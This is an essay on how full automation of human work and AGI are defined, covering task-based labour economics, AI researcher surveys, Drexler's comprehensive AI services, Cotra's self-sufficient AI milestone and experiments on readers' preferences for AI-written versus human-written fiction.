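# Full automation of human work: what it means, and whether comprehensive AI services could achieve it without general intelligence

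## Tasks, jobs and general intelligence

Full automation of human work can mean either that machines are able to do all the work people do, including creative and emotional work, or that they actually do it. Machines might be able to do everything while people go on working, because people cost less or because customers want a person. For example, the labour economist David Autor (2013) notes in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* that Nissan used robots heavily in its Japanese car plants but used far fewer in India, where wages were about a tenth as high. The robots were probably just as capable in both countries.

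Full automation is closely related to the better-known idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all or nearly all the tasks people can do. Some writers treat the two as the same. Others, especially the engineer Eric Drexler, think a large enough collection of limited systems could do all human work without a single general agent. Judging between these views requires care about what a job consists of, because full automation is a claim about jobs and much of the evidence is about tasks.

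### Splitting a job into tasks

Autor defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". Skills are the abilities that let someone carry out such tasks. A machine can take over a task without having the worker's skills. Airport kiosks hand out boarding passes and assign seats, which gate agents used to do, but no kiosk could do an agent's whole job. Computers also made agents faster at finding alternative flights and issuing new tickets. Older economic models treated labour and machinery as two inputs with fixed roles, so they could not easily describe how the same wave of technology replaced workers in some of an occupation's tasks and helped them with others.

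An occupation is a paid job made up of many tasks and the work of fitting them together. The standard American inventory of occupations is the Department of Labor's Occupational Information Network, whose public site, O*NET OnLine, lists 21 tasks for electricians. Many are manual, such as pulling insulated wire through conduit, connecting it to circuit breakers and digging trenches. Several are desk work, such as planning a layout from the job specification and local codes, estimating costs, keeping records and ordering supplies. Electricians also diagnose faults, train other workers, and advise management on whether a piece of equipment would be dangerous to keep running.

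The entries are uneven. "Use a variety of tools or equipment" describes how an electrician works and overlaps with most of the rest of the list. Another entry is keeping a current licence, which is a condition governments put on a person and hardly a unit of work. Any claim that machines can do some percentage of an occupation's tasks depends on choices like these about where one task stops and the next begins.

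Scoring tasks instead of whole jobs can greatly change the estimate of how much work could be automated. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) recounts the best-known example. Frey and Osborne scored 702 US occupations whole and estimated that 47% of jobs were at high risk of computerisation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn then looked at the tasks within those occupations and estimated 9–14% across the rich countries of the OECD. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different countries, but the estimate fell mainly because people with the same job title do quite different tasks, some of them hard to automate.

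### Automating most of a job

Suppose machines could do all of the electrician's 21 tasks except diagnosing faults. By a simple count, the job would be 95% automated, but a factory whose line had stopped for no visible reason would still have to call an electrician. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, makes the same point with a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. The tasks in such jobs are complements, meaning that doing one badly spoils the value of the others.

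So a lot depends on how one adds up the pieces. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) breaks each task into smaller activities, scores each activity from 0 to 1 for how well AI can do it, and gives the task the score of its weakest activity:

score(task) = min { score(activity) : activities in the task }

If AI can do four of a task's five activities perfectly and the fifth not at all, the minimum score is 0, which is right if nobody can finish the task without the fifth activity. The average is 0.8, which would make the task look almost automatable. To score a whole occupation, however, the method goes back to a weighted sum over tasks. An electrician's job with 20 perfect task scores and one zero would still score 0.95 if all the tasks had equal weight. The reason for not averaging activities within a task seems to apply just as well to tasks within an occupation.

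Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, instead multiply the qualities of the tasks together, so ten steps at 95% quality each give a result of about 60%. (The name comes from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 theory, itself named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.) When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend the freed hours on the rest. Good work on those bottlenecks is then worth more because the qualities multiply, so labour income can rise under partial automation. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another, the usual indices, which add up risk task by task, overstate how many people AI will displace.

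Counting tasks can also understate how much work firms would automate. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) treat production as a series of steps in a fixed order. Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps in one run, a person has to check only the report. Handing one of those steps back to a person would break the run and add another check, so a firm may leave a step to AI even if a person would do it better in isolation.

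What happens to a task then depends on the tasks before and after it, but O*NET does not record the order in which people do tasks. Demirer and colleagues took the order from business processes that practitioners had documented, and used a language model to generate it for the occupations in O*NET. Among workflows in which AI could do the same share of steps, firms used AI for less of the work when those steps were scattered than when they were next to each other. This is a correlation from an early stage of AI adoption, but it fits the theory.

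Some jobs are easier to split up than others. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, call a job a weak bundle if AI can take some of its tasks and leave a person with a narrower job. In a strong bundle, the tasks can't be separated, so AI improves the work without removing the worker. Princeton's notes on a talk about AI and jobs give some reasons why tasks might stay bundled: actions need to be synchronised, knowledge spills over from one task to another, and outcomes can be measured only jointly.

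Radiology is the usual example of a strong bundle, though not a clean one. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or ten at most. Radiology accounts for 1,041 of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices with US approval, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Yet Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in a decade. Hinton has since said that his prediction was about image analysis, which is one task in the job and may be a modest part of it. Deena Mousa, in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They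 spent the rest on work such as overseeing examinations, talking to other doctors and teaching.

A reader commenting under Mousa's article objected that the remaining 64% includes meals, teaching and hands-on procedures that many radiologists never perform, so reading scans may well fill most of a typical radiologist's working day. Case loads also rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and headcount alone cannot separate the effect of this extra demand from that of bundling. More important, machines have not taken over the reading. When Mousa wrote, in 2025, most radiology models looked for a single finding in one type of image, and by one estimate only 48% of radiologists used AI at all. The decade is therefore decent evidence that a job survives the partial automation of one of its tasks, but nobody has yet seen what happens to radiologists when machines do all of the reading.

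Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, expects the job to last until AI can do "the entirety of all the tasks". Full automation has to meet that standard, because if AI did 95% or even 99% of the tasks, people would still do the rest, possibly for better pay.

### What people mean by AGI

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" is a lower bar than the "all" of full automation, and the gap is large if tasks within a job are complements. "Economically valuable" appears to leave out unpaid work, such as raising one's own children. The charter is stricter in another respect, since the systems must outperform human workers, not just match them. The surveys that ask AI researchers about full automation use different wordings, which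 add a condition on cost. The charter also refers to "systems" in the plural and doesn't require any one of them to do most of the work.

People can disagree about whether a particular model fits this wording. Around the start of 2026, the writer Dean Ball suggested that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed, partly because the model could not yet run a vending machine at a profit, but she did not think the argument was worth much because "AGI" had become too vague. She proposed a different milestone, a population of AI systems that, with its robots, chip factories and power plants, could keep going and copying itself if every human died. Much stronger models have come out since, and the charter's wording is still as loose. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) interprets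 the company's new principles as a sign that OpenAI now puts less weight on the term, although OpenAI's *Our principles* still refers to "other AGI efforts".

"General intelligence" can mean three things. One is a single system that does everything, so that the same trained model drafts contracts, reads scans and, with a robot body, wires rooms.

General intelligence can mean a collection whose members can together do everything. A hospital performs surgery, runs a payroll and washes the sheets, although nobody on the staff can do all three. Similarly, a set of AI systems might cover every human task even if each system covered only a few. Cotra's self-sustaining population would be generally intelligent in this sense, whatever its individual members could do.

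It can also mean an agent with goals of its own. An agent is a system that chooses its actions over time in pursuit of a goal, so the word describes how a system operates, not how much it can do. In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) illustrates this with machine translation. A system translates a chemistry book better if it knows chemistry, and a novel better if it understands human motives, so the ideal translator would know nearly everything about the world. It would still only turn one string of characters into another, so Drexler does not count it as an agent, however intelligent it is. A self-driving car does count by Drexler's admittedly loose criterion, because it plans and acts in the world, though it can do little besides drive. Even then, its goals are hardly its own, because the passenger picks the destination and the task ends on arrival.

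In Drexler's experience, people who say "AGI" usually have an agent in mind. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) offers an alternative, comprehensive AI services (CAIS, unrelated to the Center for AI Safety). Each service would deliver a bounded result with bounded time and resources. Together, many such services could come to cover every task, because some of them would develop new services. The system would produce agents where they were useful, but it would not need a general agent to run it.

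If a collection of systems can count as general intelligence, then machines that did all human work could be generally intelligent and still consist of many limited systems. Drexler accepts this, and his report is subtitled *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*. The disagreement is about what the collection would have to contain. It might be unable to cover every task unless one of its members could do nearly all of them, or it might need an agent to decide what comes next in work that runs for months and that nobody has specified in advance. Drexler holds that no general agent is necessary. Anyone who disagrees has to name work that the services could not do, and the obvious candidate is fitting tasks together, which barely appears in the electrician's list of 21 tasks.

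## What a definition of full automation has to settle

People who agree that machines will soon do all human work may expect quite different things. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Ajeya Cotra recalled a panel discussion where some people predicted that within five years AI would be able to do everything the best human experts can do, and that over the ten years after that it would create more jobs than it destroyed. When Cotra asked how both could be true, they backed off and asked what AGI really meant, since they thought the world more or less had it already.

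A definition can prevent this kind of retreat, but it has to specify which tasks count, what share of them machines must do, how well and at what price they must do them, and how much human help they may have. It also has to specify whether the machines must be in use or merely possible, whether jury service and similar work counts, and whether one system must do everything.

The best-known definitions come from AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore aspects of tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as getting onto a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".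 They gave the same two instructions in a separate question about full automation of labour (FAOL), which they defined as the point when, for every occupation, unaided machines can do the work better and more cheaply than people.

If an occupation is just its tasks, HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event, and Grace and colleagues were surprised that respondents expected FAOL about seventy years later. But HLMI could arrive before FAOL if fitting tasks together does not count as a task. An electrician has to decide whether to finish wiring a panel or leave it to deal with a fault across the site. Machines that could do all 21 tasks on O*NET's list might satisfy a literal reading of HLMI and still not replace the electrician. On a looser reading, the decision is a 22nd task, so machines that satisfied HLMI could also replace the electrician.

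### Which tasks, and what share of them

Defining full automation as machines doing "every task" leaves open which tasks count. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used a specific list when they surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019. Their definition requires machines to be "collectively able to perform almost all tasks" of economic relevance, meaning more than 90% of the tasks in O*NET. Someone could in principle check which of those tasks machines can do. But the definition inherits O*NET's oddities, such as counting an electrician's licence as a task, and it excludes unpaid work.

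Zhang and colleagues called this *human-level* machine intelligence, which has the same initials as the AI Impacts term. Müller and Bostrom had earlier used HLMI for systems that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). A forecast for HLMI is therefore not much use without the definition that went with it.

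In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences about machines that could do 50%, 90% or 99% of "all unique tasks that humans are currently paid to do", without using an inventory of those tasks. Counting unique tasks presumably gives stocking shelves, which occupies millions of people, the same weight as restoring harpsichords, which occupies very few. Half of all tasks could then account for much more or much less than half of all working hours.

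Machines that can do a high percentage of all tasks could still leave very different amounts of work for humans. Suppose every occupation had 20 tasks. Machines that could do 19 of the 20 in each occupation would be able to do 95% of all tasks, which is enough for the 2019 survey, but they could not take over a single occupation. Machines that could do every task in 95% of occupations and none in the rest would also reach 95%. Most people would keep a changed job in the first case and could lose their job in the second. A 99% threshold allows less variation. Only one task in a hundred could be missing, so machines would have to be able to do every task in at least four out of five occupations.

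Respondents seem to have noticed the difference. Of the 164 people who completed the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 15 gave dates for the 99% thresholds so remote that the researchers interpreted them as "never". Only six gave such dates for AI systems together doing 90% of tasks.

Some definitions count only cognitive work. An example in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* is "top human-expert dominating AI", which matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Software could meet this definition without controlling a robot. But many jobs are hard to divide into cognitive and physical parts. An electrician diagnosing a fault is mostly thinking, but still has to open the panel and put a probe on the right terminal.

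*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) has the broadest definition. Its abstract defines AGI as AI's ability to perform all tasks that humans can perform, which would include raising one's own children. The introduction narrows this to all *cognitive* tasks, and the baseline model concentrates on those, with physical work as an extension.

The tasks in this model are much smaller than O*NET's. Teaching economics is one O*NET task, but Korinek and Suh divide it into pieces such as recalling theories, preparing slides, reading students' facial expressions and grading problem sets. They call these pieces atomistic and assume that they never change. This assumption would solve a problem with fixed lists, which cannot include jobs that nobody has invented yet. Prompt engineering was a new job, but it consists of deciding what output one wants, writing a request, reading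 the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did before language models existed. If new jobs only ever recombine old pieces, machines that can do all the pieces may well be able to do future jobs too, though it remains an open question whether they could also put the pieces together.

The model also shows why "all" differs from "nearly all". Arrange tasks by complexity, and let Φ(i) be the share of human tasks with complexity no greater than i. If machines can handle tasks up to complexity I, they can do a share Φ(I), and full automation requires

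Φ(I) = 1

Human tasks might have a maximum complexity, for instance because the brain's computing power is finite. Machines that kept improving would then eventually pass it. If there is no maximum, Φ(I) could climb to 0.99 and then 0.999 without ever reaching 1. Machines could therefore meet a 99% threshold in either case, but they could do every task only if a maximum exists.

### Better than whom

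HLMI requires machines to be better than "human workers", which could mean the average worker or the best one. The 2019 survey is more exact, using "the median human paid to do that task in 2019". Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked for the level of "a typical human". They presumably meant a typical person who does the job, because matching a typical member of the public at surgery would require almost no skill.

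*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that phrases like "better than the average human" leave out most of what decides whether a system qualifies, including which people it is compared with, on which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. Only the family based on task performance could confirm the claim. The economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that machines were replacing labour. One person did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, but the disagreement comes more from the definitions than from the state of AI in a given year.

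Beating the median is a fairly modest achievement in some kinds of work. A machine that wrote better novels than the median novelist could still be worse than almost half of novelists, and readers mostly buy books by authors well above the median. But in meter reading, there is probably little to gain from doing better than a competent worker.

The date in the 2019 wording also matters, because workers now use AI themselves. A programmer in 2026 is a much stronger competitor than the same programmer was in 2019. One of Zhang and colleagues' smaller milestones, a hacking contest, explicitly barred the human team from making substantial use of AI tools. Fixing the opponent like this makes progress easier to measure. An employer, however, chooses between a machine alone and a person who has the machine, so a machine that beats unassisted workers from 2019 does not make anyone redundant if the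 person still adds something worth paying for.

### What the work costs

The definitions of HLMI and FAOL require machines to do the work more cheaply than human workers. Those of the 2019 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues, and Korinek and Suh have no cost condition, so under them a robot that folded a shirt for $500 would count towards full automation if it folded well enough. Under a cost condition, whether a robot counts depends on local wages, as with Nissan's robots.

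Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, build their whole definition on cost. For each task, an organisation compares

cost of using AI = C′ + λR′

cost of using a person = C + λR

Here C′ and C are direct costs, R′ and R measure risk, and λ converts that risk into money according to how averse the organisation is to it. The AI's direct cost includes a share of its training cost. If training costs $1 million, that share is $10,000 for each of 100 deployments, or $10 for each of 100,000. The AI's risks include errors, breaches of regulations and damage to the organisation's reputation, while the risks of employing people include mistakes, illness and resignations.

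Suppose an AI system can process an insurance claim for $4 and a clerk can do it for $10. If risks add $8 per claim for the AI and $1 for the clerk, the totals are $12 and $11, so the clerk keeps the work. Comparing only wages and software prices would have favored the AI.

Under this definition, an organisation reaches full automation when, for every task in the model, the cheapest AI costs no more than the cheapest person. It reaches *strict* full automation when the cheapest AI costs less for every task. The weaker version allows ties, so people could do all the work in a "fully automated" organisation if they cost exactly as much as the AI. The strict version is closer to what most people would mean by the phrase, but it still defines automation by which option is cheapest, not by who does the work. Banerjee and colleagues define both versions over the listed tasks of one organisation,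 so a firm of desk workers could meet either while people elsewhere still worked as nurses and plumbers.

### How much help machines may have

The word "unaided" in the definition of HLMI rules out human help, including supervision, but not a human request for the work. AI Impacts was more specific in its questions about single tasks. In the one about wiring a new home, the machine gets a one-sentence description of the task and whatever information a person would get about the house, and must then install the wiring "without more input from humans".

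In practice, the line between being a customer and doing the work is blurred. A homeowner who rejects three kitchen layouts is acting as a customer, but an electrician who checks the machine's plan and sends it back because one circuit would overload is doing part of the job.

Checking of this sort may make up much of the remaining human work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) separates the cost of automating a task, which falls rapidly as computing gets cheaper, from the cost of verifying the result, which depends on scarce human time. It recommends organising work as a "sandwich", where people state what they want, machines do it, and people then check the result and take responsibility for it. Machines in this arrangement might do nearly everything that O*NET lists, but they would not amount to HLMI, because they would still need help and because verification is itself a task that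 people would still do.

The price of a machine's work should also include the time people spend checking it. A machine may draft a contract for a few cents, but the contract is not cheap if a lawyer has to spend an hour reading it. Researchers who leave out checking could conclude that machines are cheaper at work no client would trust them to do alone.

### Feasibility and adoption

Feasibility means that machines could do the work, and adoption means that people use them for it. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey were to count a single task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get a machine to do it in under a year, whether or not the lab would choose to. The HLMI definition has no such time limit, which would be hard to apply because no lab could build robots for all the world's physical work within a year.

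It is hard to tell whether AI could do a task when nobody has tried to make it do so. In 2022, no AI had beaten the best human players in an annual competition at the video game Angry Birds. Zhang and colleagues thought that perhaps a well-funded lab could have done so but none had tried, though the organisers suspected that the usual methods were unsuitable. So for their own milestones, Zhang and colleagues asked when AI would have "achieved and made public" the result. Outsiders can check whether a result has been made public, but a milestone defined this way may be reached late or never because nobody finds it interesting or profitable enough to pursue.

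The cost condition in HLMI makes feasibility even harder to judge. A robot that can rewire a house may cost millions at first, but might cost less than a van by the time ten thousand have been built. Anyone who says that robots could do the job more cheaply than electricians is guessing about mass production as well as AI.

Adoption is easier to define. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026), which models automation in the Marxist tradition, calls the share of labour tasks that AGI could in principle perform "technical substitutability". "Actual adoption" is the share that firms do automate, given cost, profitability and the difficulty of switching. Substitutability could be 100% while adoption was 20%. The distinction does not depend on the paper's theory of value, so it is relevant to economists of any school.

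The definition by Banerjee and colleagues falls between these two measures. It identifies the cheapest allocation of work, assuming that switching costs nothing and that no rule requires a human. An organisation might be well short of that allocation because of old contracts, union agreements or inertia.

Evidence about one of these quantities can be weak evidence about another. For example, hospitals may make little use of AI even if it could do the work, and they may not buy a system that performs impressively in a demonstration. But if machines have completely taken over a task, and people aren't correcting their work unnoticed, then automating that task is feasible.

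### Work reserved for people

The AI Impacts and 2019 surveys both make an exception for jury service, but the exceptions differ in scope. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore *aspects* of tasks for which being human is "intrinsically advantageous". A machine would still have to weigh testimony better than jurors do, but it would not need the defendant to accept it as a peer. The 2019 survey told respondents to ignore whole tasks that are "legally or culturally restricted to humans", so a machine's ability to weigh testimony is irrelevant.

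Legal restriction is also a much wider category than intrinsic advantage. Many places let only licensed people wire a building or prescribe a drug, mostly for reasons of competence and liability. If respondents had applied the 2019 instruction literally, they might have excluded a good part of medicine, law and the skilled trades. That was almost certainly not the intention, since O*NET is full of such jobs. Under a literal reading, a change in the law could also add tasks to the list and so undo full automation, even if the machines stayed the same.

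Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that a society might keep for people even when machines could do them, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. They define AGI by what machines are able to do, so these jobs need not prevent it. But they also suggest that one could read "too complex to automate" as covering tasks that society chooses not to automate. On that reading, a country that insisted on human judges would never reach full automation, however good its machines were.

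Deciding how much to exclude is probably harder than choosing the wording. Customers may want a human nurse, waiter or singer, and will sometimes pay extra for one. If every such preference made a task intrinsically human, the definition could be met while much of the workforce was still employed. If none did, a single customer who insisted on a human barber could prevent full automation for ever. The survey wordings give one easy example of what to exclude and leave respondents to judge the other cases.

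### One system or many

Most of these definitions do not require a single machine to do everything. The 2019 survey's definition includes the word "collectively", and the HLMI and FAOL definitions use the plural "machines". Banerjee and colleagues assign each task to whichever AI is cheapest, which could differ from task to task.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues are the exception, because they asked about both possibilities. Some questions were about AI systems that could collectively do a given share of human tasks, an idea they explicitly connect with Drexler's comprehensive AI services. Others were about a "broadly capable" system, a single algorithm that could do 90% or 99% of the tasks by itself. The median respondent expected a collection of systems to reach 90% some years before a single system, but gave the same date for both at 99%.

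These answers support Drexler less than they might appear to. If one system can do 99% of tasks, then AI systems can collectively do 99% of tasks, so the collective milestone cannot come later than the single-system one. The collective wording allows a thousand specialised services, a single general model, or anything between. The definitions do establish that the meaning of full automation doesn't require a single general system.

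### Machines that could carry on alone

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, avoids most of these choices by dropping the comparison with human workers. A self-sufficient population of machines, in Cotra's sense, could go on copying itself indefinitely without people. It would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build the robots that do all this. Eventually it would need new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran out. It would not have to be better or cheaper than people at any of this, as long as it kept growing.

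A self-sufficient population of machines would have to do a long list of tasks, but the list leaves out most of what people do for one another, such as cutting hair and teaching in primary schools. Such a population could therefore exist before machines were able to do all human work. Cotra expects the physical tasks to depend on general-purpose robots, which could presumably learn to cut hair, but the definition doesn't require them to.

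Conversely, machines might be able to do every human task and still not be self-sufficient, because not enough of them are in place. Cotra's example is a world in which people still build and maintain power plants, although AI could do so by operating robots. If everyone died, the AI systems might not get enough robots working before the grid failed. Planned Obsolescence treats this dependence on deployment as an advantage of the self-sufficiency milestone. Cotra expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to race to automate their own operations as soon as AI can handle them, so anyone who expects a long delay between capability and deployment disagrees with Cotra about what will happen, not just about terms.

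The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects a long delay. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his exchange with Cotra, he imagines that everybody in the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks remain. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge is about which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this work, since it is profitable to automate, or that AI will be able to work it out by reading and experimenting. The length of the delay then depends largely on how well AI handles problems that nobody has prepared it for.

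Cotra also proposes weaker milestones, such as a population that needs only a thousand unskilled people, who wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI tells them. Lee thinks the number would be more like tens of millions. Robots might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there for the other 1%, and the same applies to a great many other mines, forests and telephone poles. Percentage thresholds can therefore be misleading, because the last 1% of tasks can require far more than a handful of people if those tasks are scattered across the world.

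### Three imaginary economies

In a hypothetical office economy, machines do all the desk work that people once did but no physical work. In a costly-machine economy, machines can do every task, but they always cost more to use than people, so people still do the work. In a jury economy, machines do everything more cheaply than people and have taken over all work except jury service, which the law still requires humans to do. In all three, the machines work unaided and are as good as the best human workers at whatever they can do.

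| Definition | Office economy | Costly-machine economy | Jury economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI and FAOL | No | No | Yes |
| Over 90% of O*NET tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | Almost certainly not | Yes | Yes |
| 50% of paid tasks, collectively (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| 99% of paid tasks, collectively (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Top human-expert dominating AI | Yes, if desk work covers nearly all cognitive tasks | Yes | Yes |
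| All tasks humans can perform (Korinek and Suh) | No | Yes | Yes, if human juries are a social choice |
| Full or strict full automation (Banerjee and colleagues) | No, except in some firms | No | Depends on how the model treats the law |
| Self-sufficient AI population (Cotra) | No | No | Probably |
| Actual adoption of 100% | No | No | Not quite |

The definitions differ most on the costly-machine economy. It has full automation by any standard based purely on ability, yet everyone there works. Cotra's panellists could have been right about both of their predictions in such an economy, at least until machines became cheaper. If the machines' costs fell to exactly those of people, the economy would reach full automation in Banerjee and colleagues' sense, but not strict full automation.

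Under their definition, whether the jury economy is fully automated depends, oddly, on how a modeller represents the law, even if the machines and the law itself stay the same. A modeller could treat the law as a constraint on who may serve. The definition disregards such constraints, so the economy would count as fully automated. But the modeller could equally treat AI as unavailable for the task, or add the legal consequences of an unlawful jury to the AI's risk. The human juror would then be the cheapest choice, and the economy would not be fully automated.

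The table cannot include a verdict for the single-system questions that Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked, because the three descriptions do not specify the number of systems. In the jury economy, one general model or a hundred thousand services might do all the work. Drexler's claim is about what such services could do together, so the costly-machine economy would be enough to prove it right, even if no employer there ever used them.

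## Creative, emotional and other work valued for being done by a person

In the jury economy, the law reserves one job for people. Customers could reserve many others by preferring a human singer, nurse or priest. They might prefer a person even when a machine can do the work well. A fan might love a song and lose interest on learning that software wrote it. A homeowner with a leak, by contrast, would probably be happy with a robot plumber if one were available.

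Researchers test what machines can produce by hiding who made each work. They test what people prefer by showing everyone the same work and varying the stated author. Neither kind of experiment reveals much about paid work unless participants also have to give up something, such as money or time.

### Creative work judged blind

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with graduates of leading American creative writing programmes. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. Readers chose between pairs of passages without knowing who had written them. When the models had only instructions and examples, 28 readers with the same training as the writers strongly preferred the human passages. The 516 college-educated general readers thought the AI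 passages were better written.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on the complete works of each of 30 authors. They estimate that the trained readers then preferred the AI's writing 58% of the time and the general readers 70% of the time. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar reversal. Experts favoured the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons before fine-tuning and about 38% afterwards. Fine-tuning may have removed the clichés and ornate phrases that experts had used to recognise AI text.

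The passages were imitations, so the fine-tuned models depended on books that people had already written. A 450-word passage also needs little plot. Chakrabarty and colleagues thought that the models of the time could not keep a long narrative coherent on their own, though they expected this to change, and much stronger models have come out since. The researchers put the median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words at $81 per author, about 0.3% of what the human writers would charge for a novel of that length. That figure excludes the work of turning raw text into a publishable novel, which may be most of the job.

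People may do better against AI on longer texts. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), 15 keen readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word excerpts from Japanese, Polish and French books. They preferred the human translations, and the AI translations varied more in quality within a single book. The sample was small and the study didn't test original writing, but the experiment was much closer to reading a book than the usual tests are.

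In a New York Times quiz with five pairs of short passages, 54% of more than 86,000 people preferred the AI's writing to that of authors such as Ursula K. Le Guin, according to SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors*. FlowingData (2026) objects that such passages do not require sustained coherence. Readers also could not tell AI short stories from human ones in research from Cambridge University Press, described in Arizona Daily Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). Readers who cannot tell which story is human may still like one more than the other, but their inability to tell makes it harder for a human author to charge more for the story itself.

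### Knowing that a machine made it

People usually think less of creative work when they learn that AI made it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 565 participants rated identical paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful when researchers presented them as AI-generated. It also cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust.

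But people may still pay as much for a work they rate lower. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed that Brown had written it, and half were told that ChatGPT had. The story broke off as a professor was about to answer a student who had used AI for an assignment. Participants said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the end, and how many minutes they would spend transcribing text for it. The researchers drew a price at random and held people to their answers, so nobody had a reason to exaggerate.

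Participants who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower. Yet they offered only 0.2 cents less on average, out of about 18 cents, and would have worked for almost as long. About 37% of all participants said they would pay more for human writing, but even their offers did not differ significantly between the two groups.

This is only weak evidence about whether readers would buy AI novels. The participants were halfway through the story, so curiosity about the ending may have outweighed their objections. People who would never have opened an AI story had no chance to refuse it. The participants also made their offers in private, while some buyers may pay for human work partly to be seen supporting it.

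Abel and Johnson also offered each reader only one story. If AI can write thousands of comparable stories for almost nothing, competition will probably push the price well below 18 cents, even if readers would pay that much. Human writers would then need readers to pay extra for a human author, and Abel and Johnson found no sign that readers would.

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) did not find a reliable penalty for the AI label even in ratings. Its 254 participants each read one of two AI-written stories of about 200 words, which was labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or left unlabelled. The average rating was 4.72 out of 7 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label, a difference of about a seventh of a standard deviation. The sample was too small to rule out a penalty as large as the one Abel and Johnson found.

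The label did have a large effect on beliefs about effort. People typically guessed that the human author had spent 148 minutes on the story and the AI six. Those who guessed longer times tended to enjoy the story more, under every label. Some of the apparent preference for human authors may therefore be a preference for effort, but the correlation could also arise because people assume that a story they enjoyed took longer to write.

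Outside experiments, buyers often have no label telling them whether a person made a work. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether a human had made each of 50 pictures. People who make AI art had submitted the 26 AI pictures, so the test does not show what AI would exhibit without human selection. The median respondent was right 60% of the time. People were 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after the researchers allowed for differences between respondents and between pictures. Among those most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and most of these believed a person had made it.

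People may like a picture more when they think a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person did. Either way, a preference for human artists can protect their income only if buyers can find out who made the work. Without reliable labels, some buyers who mean to pay a person will buy machine-made work by mistake.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examined more than 500,000 English-language chatbot conversations and found that over a third involved generating fiction, including role play, fan fiction and erotica. These users evidently did not need a human author. But they may have wanted a story made to order, or one they could take part in, and most would probably never have paid a novelist to write one.

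### Emotional labour and empathy

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term *emotional labour* in *The Managed Heart* (1983) for managing one's own feelings, for a wage, to produce an outward display that puts other people in a particular state of mind. The book is about flight attendants, who hide irritation so that passengers feel welcome, and bill collectors, who may suppress sympathy so that debtors feel they have to pay. Hochschild distinguished surface acting, in which workers only put on the expression, from deep acting, in which they try to feel the emotion. Many people now also use "emotional labour" for unpaid chores like remembering relatives' birthdays.

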